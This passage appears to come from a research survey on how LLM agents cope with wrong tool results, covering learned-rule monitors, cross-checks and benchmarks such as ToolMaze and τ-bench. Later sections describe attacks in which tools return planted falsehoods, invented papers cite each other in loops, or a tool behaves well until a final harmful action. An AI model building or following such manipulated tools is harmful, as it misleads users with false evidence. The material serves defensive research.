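Automatic warnings can help agents finish more tasks when a wrong result would otherwise stop them, especially if the warnings also list other tools to try. In the main trial, four models completed 10.9% of tasks without warnings and 28.1% with them. The warnings made no measurable difference on tasks that agents usually completed despite the fault. They also can't help when the check that triggers them misses the error, and it misses many errors that look plausible.

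The trial tested Outcome Monitors, a system by Panthi and Abdelfattah. Like a schema check, it runs as ordinary code in the harness, but it can learn its rules from earlier results, so a developer doesn't have to write them. When a result breaks a rule, the harness still passes it to the model, with a note attached, and the model decides what to do.

### Learning rules from clean runs

Panthi and Abdelfattah call these rules outcome contracts. For the main trial, they mined the contracts from 400 clean runs, in which every tool worked correctly. A program looks for patterns that held in all of a tool's clean results, and accepts most kinds of pattern only after a minimum number of examples.

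| Kind of rule | What the clean runs must show | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and types | Which fields are always present, and with which types | A temperature arrives as text |
| Echoed field | At least 2 calls, with the field matching the request each time | The flight number differs from the one requested |
| Positive value | At least 3 numbers, all above zero | A negative price |
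| Allowed categories | At least 4 examples, with no more than 8 different values | An unknown currency |
| Linear relation | At least 4 pairs of numbers, including 3 distinct values, all on one line | A converted temperature that doesn't fit the formula |
| Date order | At least 2 pairs of dates, always in the same order | An end date before the start date |

A linear relation between two fields $f$ and $g$ has the form

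$$y_g=\alpha\,y_f+\beta$$

Suppose a tool that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit returned 32 for 0, 50 for 10, and twice returned 68 for 20. All four pairs fit $\alpha=1.8$ and $\beta=32$, so the program accepts the rule. If the tool later returns 95 for 25 degrees, the harness flags the result, because the rule gives 77.

The program produced 15,041 rules in under two seconds without calling a model. The rules form five overlapping sets, each learned from a different four-fifths of the tasks, so the researchers could test every task with rules learned from other tasks.

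A rule based on so few examples may be a coincidence. One rule that fired during the trials linked a shopping cart's subtotal to its number of items. In a real shop, this rule would fail as soon as customers bought things at different prices. Dip and colleagues, who reused the mining program, estimated the false-alarm rate of a rule that has held $n$ times as $1/(n+2)$, which is 17% for a rule with four examples. The measured rate was far lower, probably because the simulated tools in ToolMaze, the test used in the main trial, behave very regularly.

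### What the agent sees

If a result breaks no rule, the model gets it unchanged. Otherwise the model gets the original result and a note with the broken rule and a list of tools that could do the same job.

In one run, a weather tool returned the temperature as text instead of a whole number. The note identified the field and gave the expected and actual types. It also listed two tools: the same weather tool, in case a retry would work, and a forecast tool from another provider. The agent could use either tool, do something else or ignore the note.

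The researchers took the lists from ToolMaze's public files, which record which tools can replace each other. They didn't use the task's solution or any information about the planted fault. In 91.5% of cases, the list had at least two entries, but one was always the tool that had just returned the suspicious result, so a list of two contained only one alternative.

### How many errors the check catches

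On ToolMaze's harder tasks, the learned rules flagged 79.6% of silent errors and 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version that checked results only against a schema flagged 55% of the errors and 18% of the correct results.

The difference in false alarms matters most when errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 results were wrong, the learned rules would flag about 80 of them and 138 correct results, so 37% of the notes would be justified. The schema-only version would flag 55 wrong results and 1,782 correct ones, so only 3% of its notes would be justified.

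These rates are for single results, and an agent reads many results in a run. With a false-alarm rate of 1.39%, an agent that reads ten correct results has about a 13% chance of getting at least one false note. In a trial without faults, a similar share of runs contained one (14 of 114, or 12.3%).

Detection was much worse for errors that didn't come from ToolMaze. The researchers derived eight kinds of fault from the incidents that Wu documented, and the person who wrote the faults never saw the kinds of rule the system uses. The check caught 46.1% of these faults in runs with one model and 45.3% with another.

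In the first model's runs, the check caught 25 of 30 faults (83%) in structured values, such as values shifted into the wrong fields, but only 6 of 27 (22%) in otherwise plausible text. It missed all eight cases in which the text broke off early. It caught three of ten cases in which an error page was returned as content, as in the incident behind the invented "Hugging Face platform crisis".

A wrong number can also satisfy every learned rule. Dip and colleagues tested Outcome Monitors on tasks in which an agent had to count the catalogue records that matched several conditions. The catalogue service returned wrong counts, for example by ignoring one of the conditions. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs without a defence and 72.2% with Outcome Monitors. The rules fired in 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of the runs without one.

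### Completion in the main trial

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a set of tasks that each require a chain of calls to some of 270 simulated tools. For example, an agent might have to look up a share price and then convert it to euros. Panthi and Abdelfattah chose 80 of the harder tasks, which typically need about 7 to 11 calls. Each task had one silent error. In half of the tasks, the error affected only the first call to a tool, and in the other half, it affected every call to that tool.

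Each model attempted every task once with the notes and once without. Both times, the same standing instructions warned that tools may return unexpected data and told the agent to consider whether values made sense, so the trial measures what the notes add to a general warning.

| Model | Completed without notes | Completed with notes | Gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 of 80 | 27 of 80 | 15 / 2 |
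| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 of 80 | 23 of 80 | 14 / 4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 12 / 0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 of 80 | 25 of 80 | 21 / 1 |
| All four | 35 of 320 | 90 of 320 | 62 / 7 |

The gain was 17.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.25 to 23.44). In a separate trial with MiniMax M3, from a third developer, the increase was similar, from 5 to 20 of 80 tasks.

The notes also helped when the two DeepSeek models could use extended reasoning. The results above come from runs without it, which might have made the models easier to help. With up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, the DeepSeek models completed only 27 of 160 runs without notes and 55 with them. The extra reasoning alone made almost no difference.

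Agents often followed the notes' suggestions. After 48.6% of the notes, the agent next called one of the listed alternatives. After 33.5% it called some other tool, after 14.0% it tried the same tool again, and after 3.9% it made no more calls. Still, 230 of the 320 runs with notes failed. The two DeepSeek models completed 65% of a separate set of ToolMaze tasks that had no faults, so the notes seem to have offset only part of the faults' effect.

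In their own ToolMaze runs, with seven other models and 180 tasks, Dip and colleagues compared Outcome Monitors with a checklist in the prompt. Agents completed 30.5% of the tasks that had silent errors when they used Outcome Monitors, compared with 23.2% when they used the checklist. Success on tasks without faults was about the same, at 57.1% and 55.5%. A second group therefore also found a benefit on ToolMaze, although it didn't test agents with no defence there.

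### The simulated shop

Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran 50 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the simulated shop. They tried each task with two faults in the order record: a status that doesn't exist, and a net payment that doesn't match the item total.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the notes raised completion from 41 to 55 of 100 runs. All of the gain came from the invalid status, where completion rose from 6 to 20 of 50 and no run got worse. With the wrong payment, agents completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the notes. V4 Pro gained 12 points overall. It gained 18 points with the invalid status and 6 with the wrong payment, though the 6-point gain is statistically unclear.

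The researchers chose both faults because their rules could describe them. The shop trial therefore shows that agents can use a correct warning, but it doesn't test whether the check would find errors in general.

### Why some trials found no gain

The wrong payment made little difference partly because most agents completed those tasks anyway. The same happened in AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. The check fired in all 32 runs that had both a fault and the monitor, but agents completed 25 of 32 tasks with the notes and 25 without them.

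In an earlier, smaller AppWorld sample, notes seemed to help when a value had the wrong type, as completion rose from 12 to 15 of 18 runs. In the 32-task trial, completion for that fault fell from 13 to 11 of 16 runs. Neither change is large enough to be strong evidence of an effect.

The notes rescued a fairly similar share of failing runs in most of these trials, so the overall gain depended heavily on how many runs were failing. Let $b$ be the share of faulty runs that succeed without notes, $r$ the share of failing runs that succeed with notes, and $l$ the share of successful runs that fail with notes. Then

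$$\text{gain}=(1-b)\,r-b\,l$$

In the main ToolMaze trial, agents failed 285 runs without notes and succeeded in 62 of these with notes, so $r$ was 22%. In AppWorld, agents failed 7 runs without notes and succeeded in 2 of these (29%) with notes, but they also failed 2 of the 25 runs that had succeeded without notes. Because most AppWorld runs succeeded without notes, more runs could get worse than could improve. Some of the changes in both directions are probably ordinary variation between runs.

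Completion didn't change with the faults based on Wu's incidents either. Agents completed 67.5% and 65.0% of those tasks without notes. But at least 27 of the 122 runs without notes that the researchers could trace carried a corrupted value into a later call or the final answer, and 17 of those 27 still counted as successful. A note might therefore prevent an error without changing the completion rate.

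### Is the list of tools what helps?

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the parts of the note separately. In the most important control, the two DeepSeek models attempted 57 tasks under three conditions: with no notes, with a general warning and a list of tools, and with the same warning but no list.

| Condition | Completed |
|---|---|
| No note | 29 of 114 |
| Warning without the list | 30 of 114 |
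| Warning with the list | 43 of 114 |

Removing the list eliminated almost all of the gain. The difference between the two warnings was 11.4 points, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 20.2. Most of that difference came from V4 Pro, and it wasn't statistically clear for Flash alone.

In this control, however, the harness attached the warning to every result, right or wrong, so it gave the agent no information about which results to doubt. It isn't surprising that the warning failed without the list. A warning without a list might work better if it appeared only on suspicious results, but Panthi and Abdelfattah's controls didn't test this.

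Other controls attached notes only when the check fired, but they all included the list. Agents completed 40 of 114 runs with a description of the broken rule and 43 with a general caution. In another comparison, they completed 33 runs when the warning came with the suspicious result and 32 when the harness delayed it until the next result that looked normal. These trials could have missed differences of up to about 18 points, so the warning's details and timing may still matter.

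The comparison of timing raises doubts about how much the check itself contributes. Agents that got a warning and a list with every result completed 46 runs, more than either of the other groups with notes. The check did reduce the number of warnings, from about 600 per model to between 80 and 91. But the notes also gave agents useful information they had no other direct way of getting, because none of the 270 tool descriptions mentioned which tools could replace each other. A developer could put that information in the tool descriptions from the start, which might provide some of the benefit without any monitor.

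A list of alternative tools is also unusually useful in ToolMaze because its faults affect only one tool in each group of alternatives. An agent that switches to a listed alternative therefore normally gets a working tool. In real use, two weather services might share a data source and return the same wrong forecast.

The list can't explain all of Panthi and Abdelfattah's results. In the simulated shop, the notes told the agent to use the available tools but didn't name any, and completion with the invalid status still rose by 28 points. The researchers had changed only the text the agent read, so the shop's records were still correct. An agent that distrusted the status could perhaps have completed the customer's request.

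A trial of the schema-only check on ToolMaze gave a similar result. Only 12.0% of the check's notes listed more than one tool, compared with 91.9% of those from the learned rules. Yet DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 21 of 80 tasks with the schema-only notes, 25 with the learned rules and 13 with neither. The gain from the schema-only notes narrowly missed statistical significance, and some of it may have come from retrying the same tool, which works when the fault affects only the first call.

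### Agents that ignore a correct warning

In the catalogue tasks, Dip and colleagues also tried warnings based on a stronger check, which sends extra queries to the same API and caught nearly all the wrong counts. With a plain warning from this check, 70.1% of answers were still wrong, compared with 74.0% without a defence. Agents did react to warnings from an earlier version of the check. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Yang and colleagues found similar behaviour in the code task, where agents often doubted a result and used it anyway.

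| Note to the agent | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 |
| Warning | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| Warning that names other tools | 37.2 | 9.8 | 52.9 |
| Warning, with permission not to answer | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 |

Naming other tools roughly halved the share of wrong answers, but agents gave up more often instead of finding the right count. Explicitly allowing agents to answer that the count can't be determined had a similar but larger effect, though the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59% across models. A test that measures only completed tasks would miss this drop in wrong answers.

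The effect of the plain warning also differed greatly between three newer models. It reduced wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 62.3% to 53.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. When the catalogue worked correctly, the three models' average accuracy fell from 92.1% without the warning system to 71.8% with it. The reason is unclear, since the check raised no false alarms on correct counts when the researchers tested it without a model. The seven open-weight models showed no such drop.

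### A note or a second model?

A developer could instead have another model review the agent's work. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) proposed a reviewer that reads each tool call before the harness runs it and can send it back for revision. With GPT-4o as both agent and reviewer, this raised the average score on a later version of τ-bench from 48.7% to 55.8%. Only the telecom score improved, while the airline and retail scores fell slightly.

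Panthi and Abdelfattah built a version of this reviewer with the DeepSeek models and compared it with their notes, using another 80 ToolMaze tasks. Both models attempted every task under each condition.

| Condition | Completed | Gain in points | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29 of 160 | | $1.85 |
| Outcome Monitors | 53 of 160 | 15.0 | $1.98 (+7%) |
| Reviewer | 35 of 160 | 3.75 | $11.09 (+498%) |

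With the notes, the agent completed 24 more runs for an extra 13 cents, or about half a cent per additional run. With the reviewer, it completed six more for $9.24, or about $1.54 each, and that gain wasn't statistically clear. The reviewer cost more because it could add up to five rounds of review to each call, while the notes only lengthened the agent's own conversation.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewer. It checks calls before they run, so it can catch a wrong result only when the agent tries to use that result in a later call. It also doesn't get the list of alternative tools. The researchers used a general review prompt and different models from the original, and a reviewer tuned to ToolMaze might do better. But Dip and colleagues also found little benefit when they adapted the reviewer to the catalogue tasks. It left 73.8% of answers wrong, and it lowered accuracy from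 84.9% to 80.4% when the catalogue worked correctly.

### How common must faults be?

All the trials that found a gain planted a fault in every run they counted. As with instructions to doubt a tool, the overall effect in normal use depends on how common faults are. If $p$ is the share of runs with a fault, $g$ the gain on those runs and $h$ the harm that false notes do on clean runs, then

$$\text{net effect}=p\,g-(1-p)\,h$$

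The main trial gives $g=17.2$ points. To estimate $h$, Panthi and Abdelfattah ran 57 tasks without faults on the two DeepSeek models. Agents completed 74 of 114 runs with the monitor and 74 without it. Five runs succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it, so the best estimate of $h$ is zero. With these figures, the notes help whenever some runs have faults. If 5% of runs have a fault, the notes raise overall completion by about 0.9 points.

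The estimate of $h$ is very uncertain, however, because the trial without faults was small. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.26 points to a gain of the same size. Taking the unfavourable ends of both intervals, with $g=11.25$ and $h=5.26$, the notes help only if

$$p>\frac{h}{g+h}=\frac{5.26}{11.25+5.26}\approx 0.32$$

On these figures, the notes would be worth having only if nearly a third of all runs had a fault. If 5% of runs had one, the notes would lower completion by 4.4 points.

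This combination is pessimistic because it requires both estimates to be wrong in the bad direction. The notes also appeared in only 12.3% of clean runs, so a false note would have to ruin about 43% of those runs to cause a loss of 5.26 points. That seems unlikely, since the agent can ignore the note, but the data don't exclude it. To show that the notes are worthwhile when 5% of runs have a fault, a trial would have to rule out a loss of more than about 0.9 points on clean runs. With the same design, that would take around 4,000 pairs of runs instead of 114.

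The calculation also assumes that faults in normal use do as much damage as those in ToolMaze. If agents usually complete their tasks despite the faults, as they did in AppWorld, $g$ may be close to zero, and even a small $h$ would then outweigh it.

No trial of Outcome Monitors measured whether agents recover from naturally occurring failures. The nearest evidence comes from 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. The researchers learned rules from some of each tool's responses and applied them to others, flagging 0.80% of the latter. One flagged response had a success code but contained an error message about an invalid airport identifier. Another was an empty record from a tool that normally returned market data.

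If every flag marked a real fault and faults were independent, about 8% of ten-call runs would contain a fault. The true figure could be lower, because the researchers didn't verify each flag and an unfamiliar field is often harmless, or higher, because the check misses many errors that look plausible. All the flags came from 54 of the 427 tools, so the share of faulty runs probably depends heavily on which tools an agent uses. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore advise developers to measure the rates of faults and false notes on their own tools before relying on the gain.

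## Does checking against a second source help?

Checking a tool result against a second source helps only if the two sources don't make the same mistake and the agent can still do the task when they disagree. In the most detailed test, a check that ran every search twice blocked every corrupted result. It raised one model's score by up to 5.9 points but lowered another's by up to 4.8, probably because that model could answer very little without search results.

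### Ways to get a second answer

The simplest cross-check is to repeat the query and see whether the tool returns the same result. The agent or the harness can also query a different tool, such as a second weather service, or reach the answer by a different method. The agent can also use the model's own memory as the second source, as the VERIFY prompt encouraged.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes several such checks for agents that work on the web. The harness fetches every page the agent cites, reruns the agent's calculations and looks up important facts in other sources. If the agent reports that a share closed at $150 and a separate financial service gives $148.50, the harness flags the difference. The checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds.

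Repeating a call is safe only when the tool just reads data. If a payment goes through but the tool reports a timeout, a second call may pay again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) presents a wrapper that checks whether the action took effect and repeats the call only if it didn't.

### When two sources share a fault

A cross-check misses an error when the second source returns the same wrong answer. If $e$ is the chance that the first source is wrong, then

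$$P(\text{missed error}) = e\cdot P(\text{second source agrees}\mid \text{first source is wrong})$$

Suppose two weather services are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time, so comparing them reveals at least 95% of the first service's errors. But if four fifths of each service's errors come from a data feed they share, comparing them reveals only about a fifth of those errors.

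A disagreement also doesn't show which source is wrong. If the errors are independent, the first service is right and the second wrong in 4.75% of cases, and the reverse is equally common. A harness that discards every disputed result would therefore discard about as many correct results as wrong ones.

Tao and Yin distinguish checks that run a new operation from checks that use a different data source. In all 133 of their original data-analysis tasks, agents could recompute an answer from the source table but had no second table to compare it with, so no check would have caught an error in the table itself.

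In a smaller experiment, Tao and Yin varied only the evidence that agents received the second time. Agents first answered 24 questions about public data on penguins, cars and bicycle hire using a corrupted result. They then either reviewed that work or started again, with two runs of each task. With clean evidence, they got 47 of 48 answers right by reviewing and 48 of 48 by starting again. When the tool returned the corrupted value again, they got none right either way.

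Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which a tool could return wrong results repeatedly. In 101 of them, the agent checked the wrong answer and still adopted it, and in 78 of those, every relevant check had also returned corrupted data. The second attempt also added time, raising the average per task from 17 seconds to between 34 and 40 in the tests with a single fault.

A second language model isn't fully independent of the first either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of model errors, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, random errors would coincide only a third of the time. The errors of larger, more accurate models were even more alike.

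Song's own experiment found some benefit from mixing models, though on a different task. Models reviewed 30 programs and documents containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

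### A check that repeats every search

Zhang and colleagues tested repeated queries on HotpotQA, with 30, 50 or 70% of the search results corrupted. For each query, the simulated search tool drew two results independently and compared their words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the two results, their Jaccard overlap is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the overlap was at least 0.5, the agent received the result. Otherwise, it received a message that the search had found nothing.

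The check accepted no corrupted results at any of the three rates, because two corrupted results were never similar enough to pass. In the calculator pilot described earlier, however, the tool returned the same wrong number whenever the agent repeated a calculation, so the same check would have accepted every one of those errors.

Word overlap is also a crude measure of agreement. "Laika orbited the Earth in 1957" and "Albert II orbited the Earth in 1957" share five of their eight distinct words, an overlap of 0.625, so they would pass despite contradicting each other. Two correct passages that state the same fact in different words could fail.

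### How much good evidence does the check discard?

If a fraction $p$ of results is corrupted and the two samples are independent, both are clean with probability $(1-p)^2$. This table compares this probability with the share of results the check accepted for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Corruption rate | One sample clean | Both samples clean | Accepted by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 527 of 1,043 (50.5%) |
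| 50% | 50% | 25% | 257 of 1,106 (23.2%) |
| 70% | 30% | 9% | 106 of 1,279 (8.3%) |

The last two columns differ by no more than chance would explain. The check therefore seems to have accepted a result only when both samples were clean, and to have discarded good evidence whenever only one was corrupted. At 30% corruption, exactly one sample would be corrupted on 42% of queries. With the check, an agent received true evidence from about half of its searches and nothing from the rest, when it would have received true evidence from 70% without the check.

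Qwen also searched more as the check rejected more results, from about 3.5 searches per question at 30% corruption to 4.3 at 70%. Each extra search used one of the agent's eight steps.

A harness could discard less evidence by running the query a third time when the first two results disagree and keeping whichever result appears twice. If corrupted results never match each other, this would return a clean result for 78% of queries at 30% corruption, instead of 49%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this version.

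### The limit set by the fallback

A check that removes a misleading result leaves the agent with no evidence, so its benefit depends on how well the agent does without any. We can estimate the limit on this benefit from Zhang and colleagues' scores. On HotpotQA, Qwen scores 44.8 with correct evidence ($C$), 22.3 with no evidence ($N$) and 4.7 with misleading evidence ($M$). The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B are 39.1, 2.9 and 0.1.

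For simplicity, suppose each question needs only one search. The expected score without a check is then $(1-p)C+pM$. A perfect detector, which removes every misleading result and keeps every true one, would raise it to $(1-p)C+pN$, a gain of $p(N-M)$.

The repeated search does worse than a perfect detector because it also discards true evidence. This happens when the result the agent would have received is clean but the second sample isn't, which has probability $p(1-p)$. The expected change in score is

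$$\Delta=p(N-M)-p(1-p)(C-N)$$

The first term is the benefit of removing misleading evidence, and the second is the harm from losing true evidence. The table compares these estimates with the changes in F1 that Zhang and colleagues measured.

| Model | Corruption rate | Perfect detector, estimated | Repeated search, estimated | Repeated search, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | +5.3 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
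| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | +8.8 | +3.2 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | +12.3 | +7.6 | +5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | +0.8 | −6.8 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | +1.4 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | +2.0 | −5.6 | −4.8 |

The estimate predicts the correct direction in all six cases. It overestimates Llama's losses, probably because a real agent searches several times and can still find the evidence after a rejected search. For the same reason, the close match for Qwen must be partly luck.

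By this estimate, even a perfect detector would raise Llama's score by no more than two points, because Llama scores only 2.9 without evidence. Raising it further requires another source of facts.

The formula also shows when the repeated search is worthwhile. The change is positive only if

$$p>1-\frac{N-M}{C-N}$$

This gives a threshold of 22% for Qwen and 92% for Llama. For GPT-4o, whose scores were 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8, the check would help at any corruption rate, because misleading evidence lowers its score far more than missing evidence does. The GPT-4o result is a prediction, since Zhang and colleagues didn't try the check on that model.

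### Questions the model can already answer

If the fallback limits how much the check helps, the check should help most on questions that a model can answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern in Qwen's results. Asked directly, without an agent loop, Qwen answered 73 of the 300 questions correctly. With 70% corruption, the check raised the success rate on those questions by 27.4 percentage points (about 20 more correct answers) and lowered it on the other 227 by 1.3 points (about three fewer).

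The researchers divided the questions in four ways and tested each division at three corruption rates. In all 12 comparisons, the check helped on the questions Qwen seemed to know. On the questions it didn't seem to know, the check made results slightly worse in 11 comparisons and made no difference in one.

However, the evidence of harm is weak. Before the analysis, the researchers set a threshold of $p<0.01$ for both groups, and none of the 12 results for the harder questions met it. The lowest p-value was 0.03, which could easily occur by chance among that many comparisons.

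The division that produced the largest gain, 50 points, is also partly circular. It counts a question as known if Qwen answered it correctly in the agent loop with no evidence, and the check puts Qwen in nearly the same situation when it rejects a result.

### Optional checks often go unused

A cross-check can help only if the agent uses it. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems and corrupted at most one tool result per run. In one condition, the harness told the agent to check its work after it first tried to submit an answer. In two others, the agent could choose to consult a fresh copy of the model, or a tool that checked the result by a different operation, such as substituting a root into the equation.

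| Check | Haiku, correct | Sonnet, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Required review of its own work | 100% | 100% |
| Optional fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional different operation | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Agents consulted the fresh copy in only 7 of 54 runs and the different operation in 19 of 55. They gave the right final answer in 25 of the 26 runs where they used one of these checks. The checks might therefore have helped more if the harness had run them every time. But agents may have used them mainly when an error was already obvious, in which case the success rate would be lower on other problems.

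The perfect scores with the required review are also partly due to the fault occurring only once. In one run, the tool returned 88/5 for the value of $2x^2-2$ at $x=3$. Sonnet worked out that it should be 16, called the tool again and got 16. A tool with a lasting fault would have returned 88/5 again. In 11 of the 55 corrupted runs with the review, the agent repeated the identical call and received the true value. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without tools.

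The required review caused few false alarms. Each model challenged a correct tool result in one of 31 clean runs (3.2%), and neither model's accuracy fell. With so few runs, the true rate could be several times higher.

### Sources that support each other's falsehoods

An attacker who controls several sources can make them agree. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, a paper from Imperial College London, tests agents under these conditions with POTEMKIN, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return.

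In one test, agents judged whether claims were true after reading ten search results, some of which contained false information. In another, agents searched for literature in a database of 9,878 real papers to which the researchers had added invented ones. The invented papers cited each other in loops, so following references, a normal way to check whether other work supports a paper, led from one invented paper to the next.

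The researchers tested five older models, then repeated part of the experiment with five newer ones, whose results are shown in the table. The error rate is for tests in which half the search results were false, and it leaves out cases where the agent declined to give a verdict.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Runs that opened an invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
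| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Among the older models, one false passage out of ten raised the share of wrong verdicts from 7.9% to 40.2%, and five raised it to 57.9%. The agents evidently weren't siding with the majority of their sources, though some of the other passages may not have addressed the claim.

When asked for the most influential papers on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B both recommended an invented survey. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that the original Adam paper was missing from the results and relied on its memory, which was a useful second source because the attacker couldn't alter it.

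The researchers tried two simple defences. One filtered out text to which a language model assigned a low probability. The other, spotlighting, prompted the agent to scrutinise tool results.

| Defence | False claims succeeded | Citation loops succeeded | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 48.5% | 83% |
| Filter | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Spotlighting | 14% | 0% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 0% | 58% |

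Both defences stopped the citation loops, but agents then rejected so many genuine results that they completed 25 to 35 percentage points fewer clean tasks. Spotlighting reduced harm from false claims by 27 points but lowered completion of clean tasks by 29 points. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, spotlighting does more good than harm only when attackers interfere with more than about half of all tasks. The figures are preliminary and, oddly, agents completed more clean tasks with both defences than with either alone.

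Neither defence compares sources. The researchers suggest comparing them and tracking where each one comes from, but they haven't tested either idea. Tracking origins would matter because a check that only counts supporting papers could count the invented ones too.

### Tools that behave well until the last step

Repeated queries can also give false reassurance if a tool returns normal results until the agent is about to do something important. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such cases, TRUST-Bench, with 1,970 episodes adapted from existing tests of agents. In each episode, an agent tries a tool three times and then proposes a final action, such as exporting a document, which a defence must decide whether to allow.

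In the harmful episodes, the tool has a hidden condition that only the final action meets. Each has a benign counterpart with the same task and outward interface, but with a safeguard restored, such as a required review. A defence therefore can't succeed just by blocking every export.

The three trials of the tool follow a fixed plan. The first collects a normal response. The second checks that identifiers and checksums match (a checksum is a short code that changes if the data does). The third tests the tool's consistency in a sandbox. The researchers chose three trials after trying different numbers with GPT-5.4 as a judge. With one or two trials, GPT-5.4 allowed every action. With three, it blocked 56.5% of the harmful actions and 29.4% of the benign ones.

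Their defence, VISTA-Guard, doesn't ask a second source. It summarises the three trials as counts of warnings, mismatches and changed identifiers, and adds a summary of the proposed action. A language model trained on labelled episodes then scores the labels "low risk" and "high risk". If $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the log-probabilities of the two labels, the risk is

$$r=\frac{e^{s_{\text{high}}}}{e^{s_{\text{low}}}+e^{s_{\text{high}}}}$$

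VISTA-Guard blocks the action if $r$ reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using only the training data.

| Defence | Harmful actions allowed | Benign actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| VISTA-Guard with Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| Simple word-based classifier, same input | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, untrained | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Keyword rules | 93.3% | 1.5% |

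GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model than Mistral-7B, yet as a judge it blocked four fifths of the benign actions. The comparison favours VISTA-Guard, because its model was trained on episodes from the same benchmark and GPT-5.4 was not. Even the simple classifier, given the same training data and summaries as VISTA-Guard, did far better than GPT-5.4.

VISTA-Guard raised more false alarms on unfamiliar tools. In 9,216 episodes from two other benchmarks, it allowed 2.4% of harmful actions but blocked 25.5% of benign ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 actions were harmful, it would block about 98 of them along with about 2,500 benign actions, so fewer than 4% of the actions it blocked would be harmful.

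The benchmark may also make the harmful tools too easy to recognise. In one of the researchers' examples, two of the three trials had already shown a checksum mismatch before the agent proposed its action. An attacker could build a tool that passes all three trials, and VISTA-Guard would then have only the proposed action to judge. A version that Yan and colleagues trained on the proposed action alone blocked 89.0% of benign actions.

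## Do stronger or specially trained models resist wrong results unaided?

Stronger models usually adopt fewer wrong results than weaker ones, but four frontier models still adopted about half of the wrong answers that researchers planted in web search results. Training models to resist wrong results has had little success, and some attempts made the model worse at using correct ones. Training models to recover from errors that the tool reports has worked much better.

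### Larger models in the same family

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models, including six pairs in which both models come from the same family. This table shows how often, in per cent, the smaller and then the larger model of each pair adopted plausible errors (30B means 30 billion parameters).

| Smaller and larger model | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B and 235B | 81.9 → 75.7 | 42.2 → 38.6 | 52.2 → 37.9 |
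| Qwen3 with reasoning, 30B and 235B | 63.1 → 57.7 | 32.5 → 35.5 | 39.4 → 19.2 |
| Gemma 4, 12B and 31B | 78.9 → 66.0 | 61.4 → 22.5 | 21.0 → 20.4 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 81.4 → 77.2 | 54.9 → 28.6 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano and mini | 83.4 → 72.0 | 40.5 → 23.9 | 60.4 → 48.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.7 Flash | 44.0 → 41.1 | 45.4 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 8.3 |

The larger model did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons, although the two Gemini models also differ in version. The gains were uneven. The larger Gemma adopted the sub-agent's false claims 39 points less often than the smaller one, but was hardly any better with the code executor.

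A larger model stores more knowledge, so it more often has its own answer to compare with the tool's. This seems to matter a lot in search. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy without the tool and adoption of plausible errors is −0.72, calculated from Yang and colleagues' figures. But extra knowledge doesn't explain everything, because the larger model also had the lower override rate in five of the six pairs.

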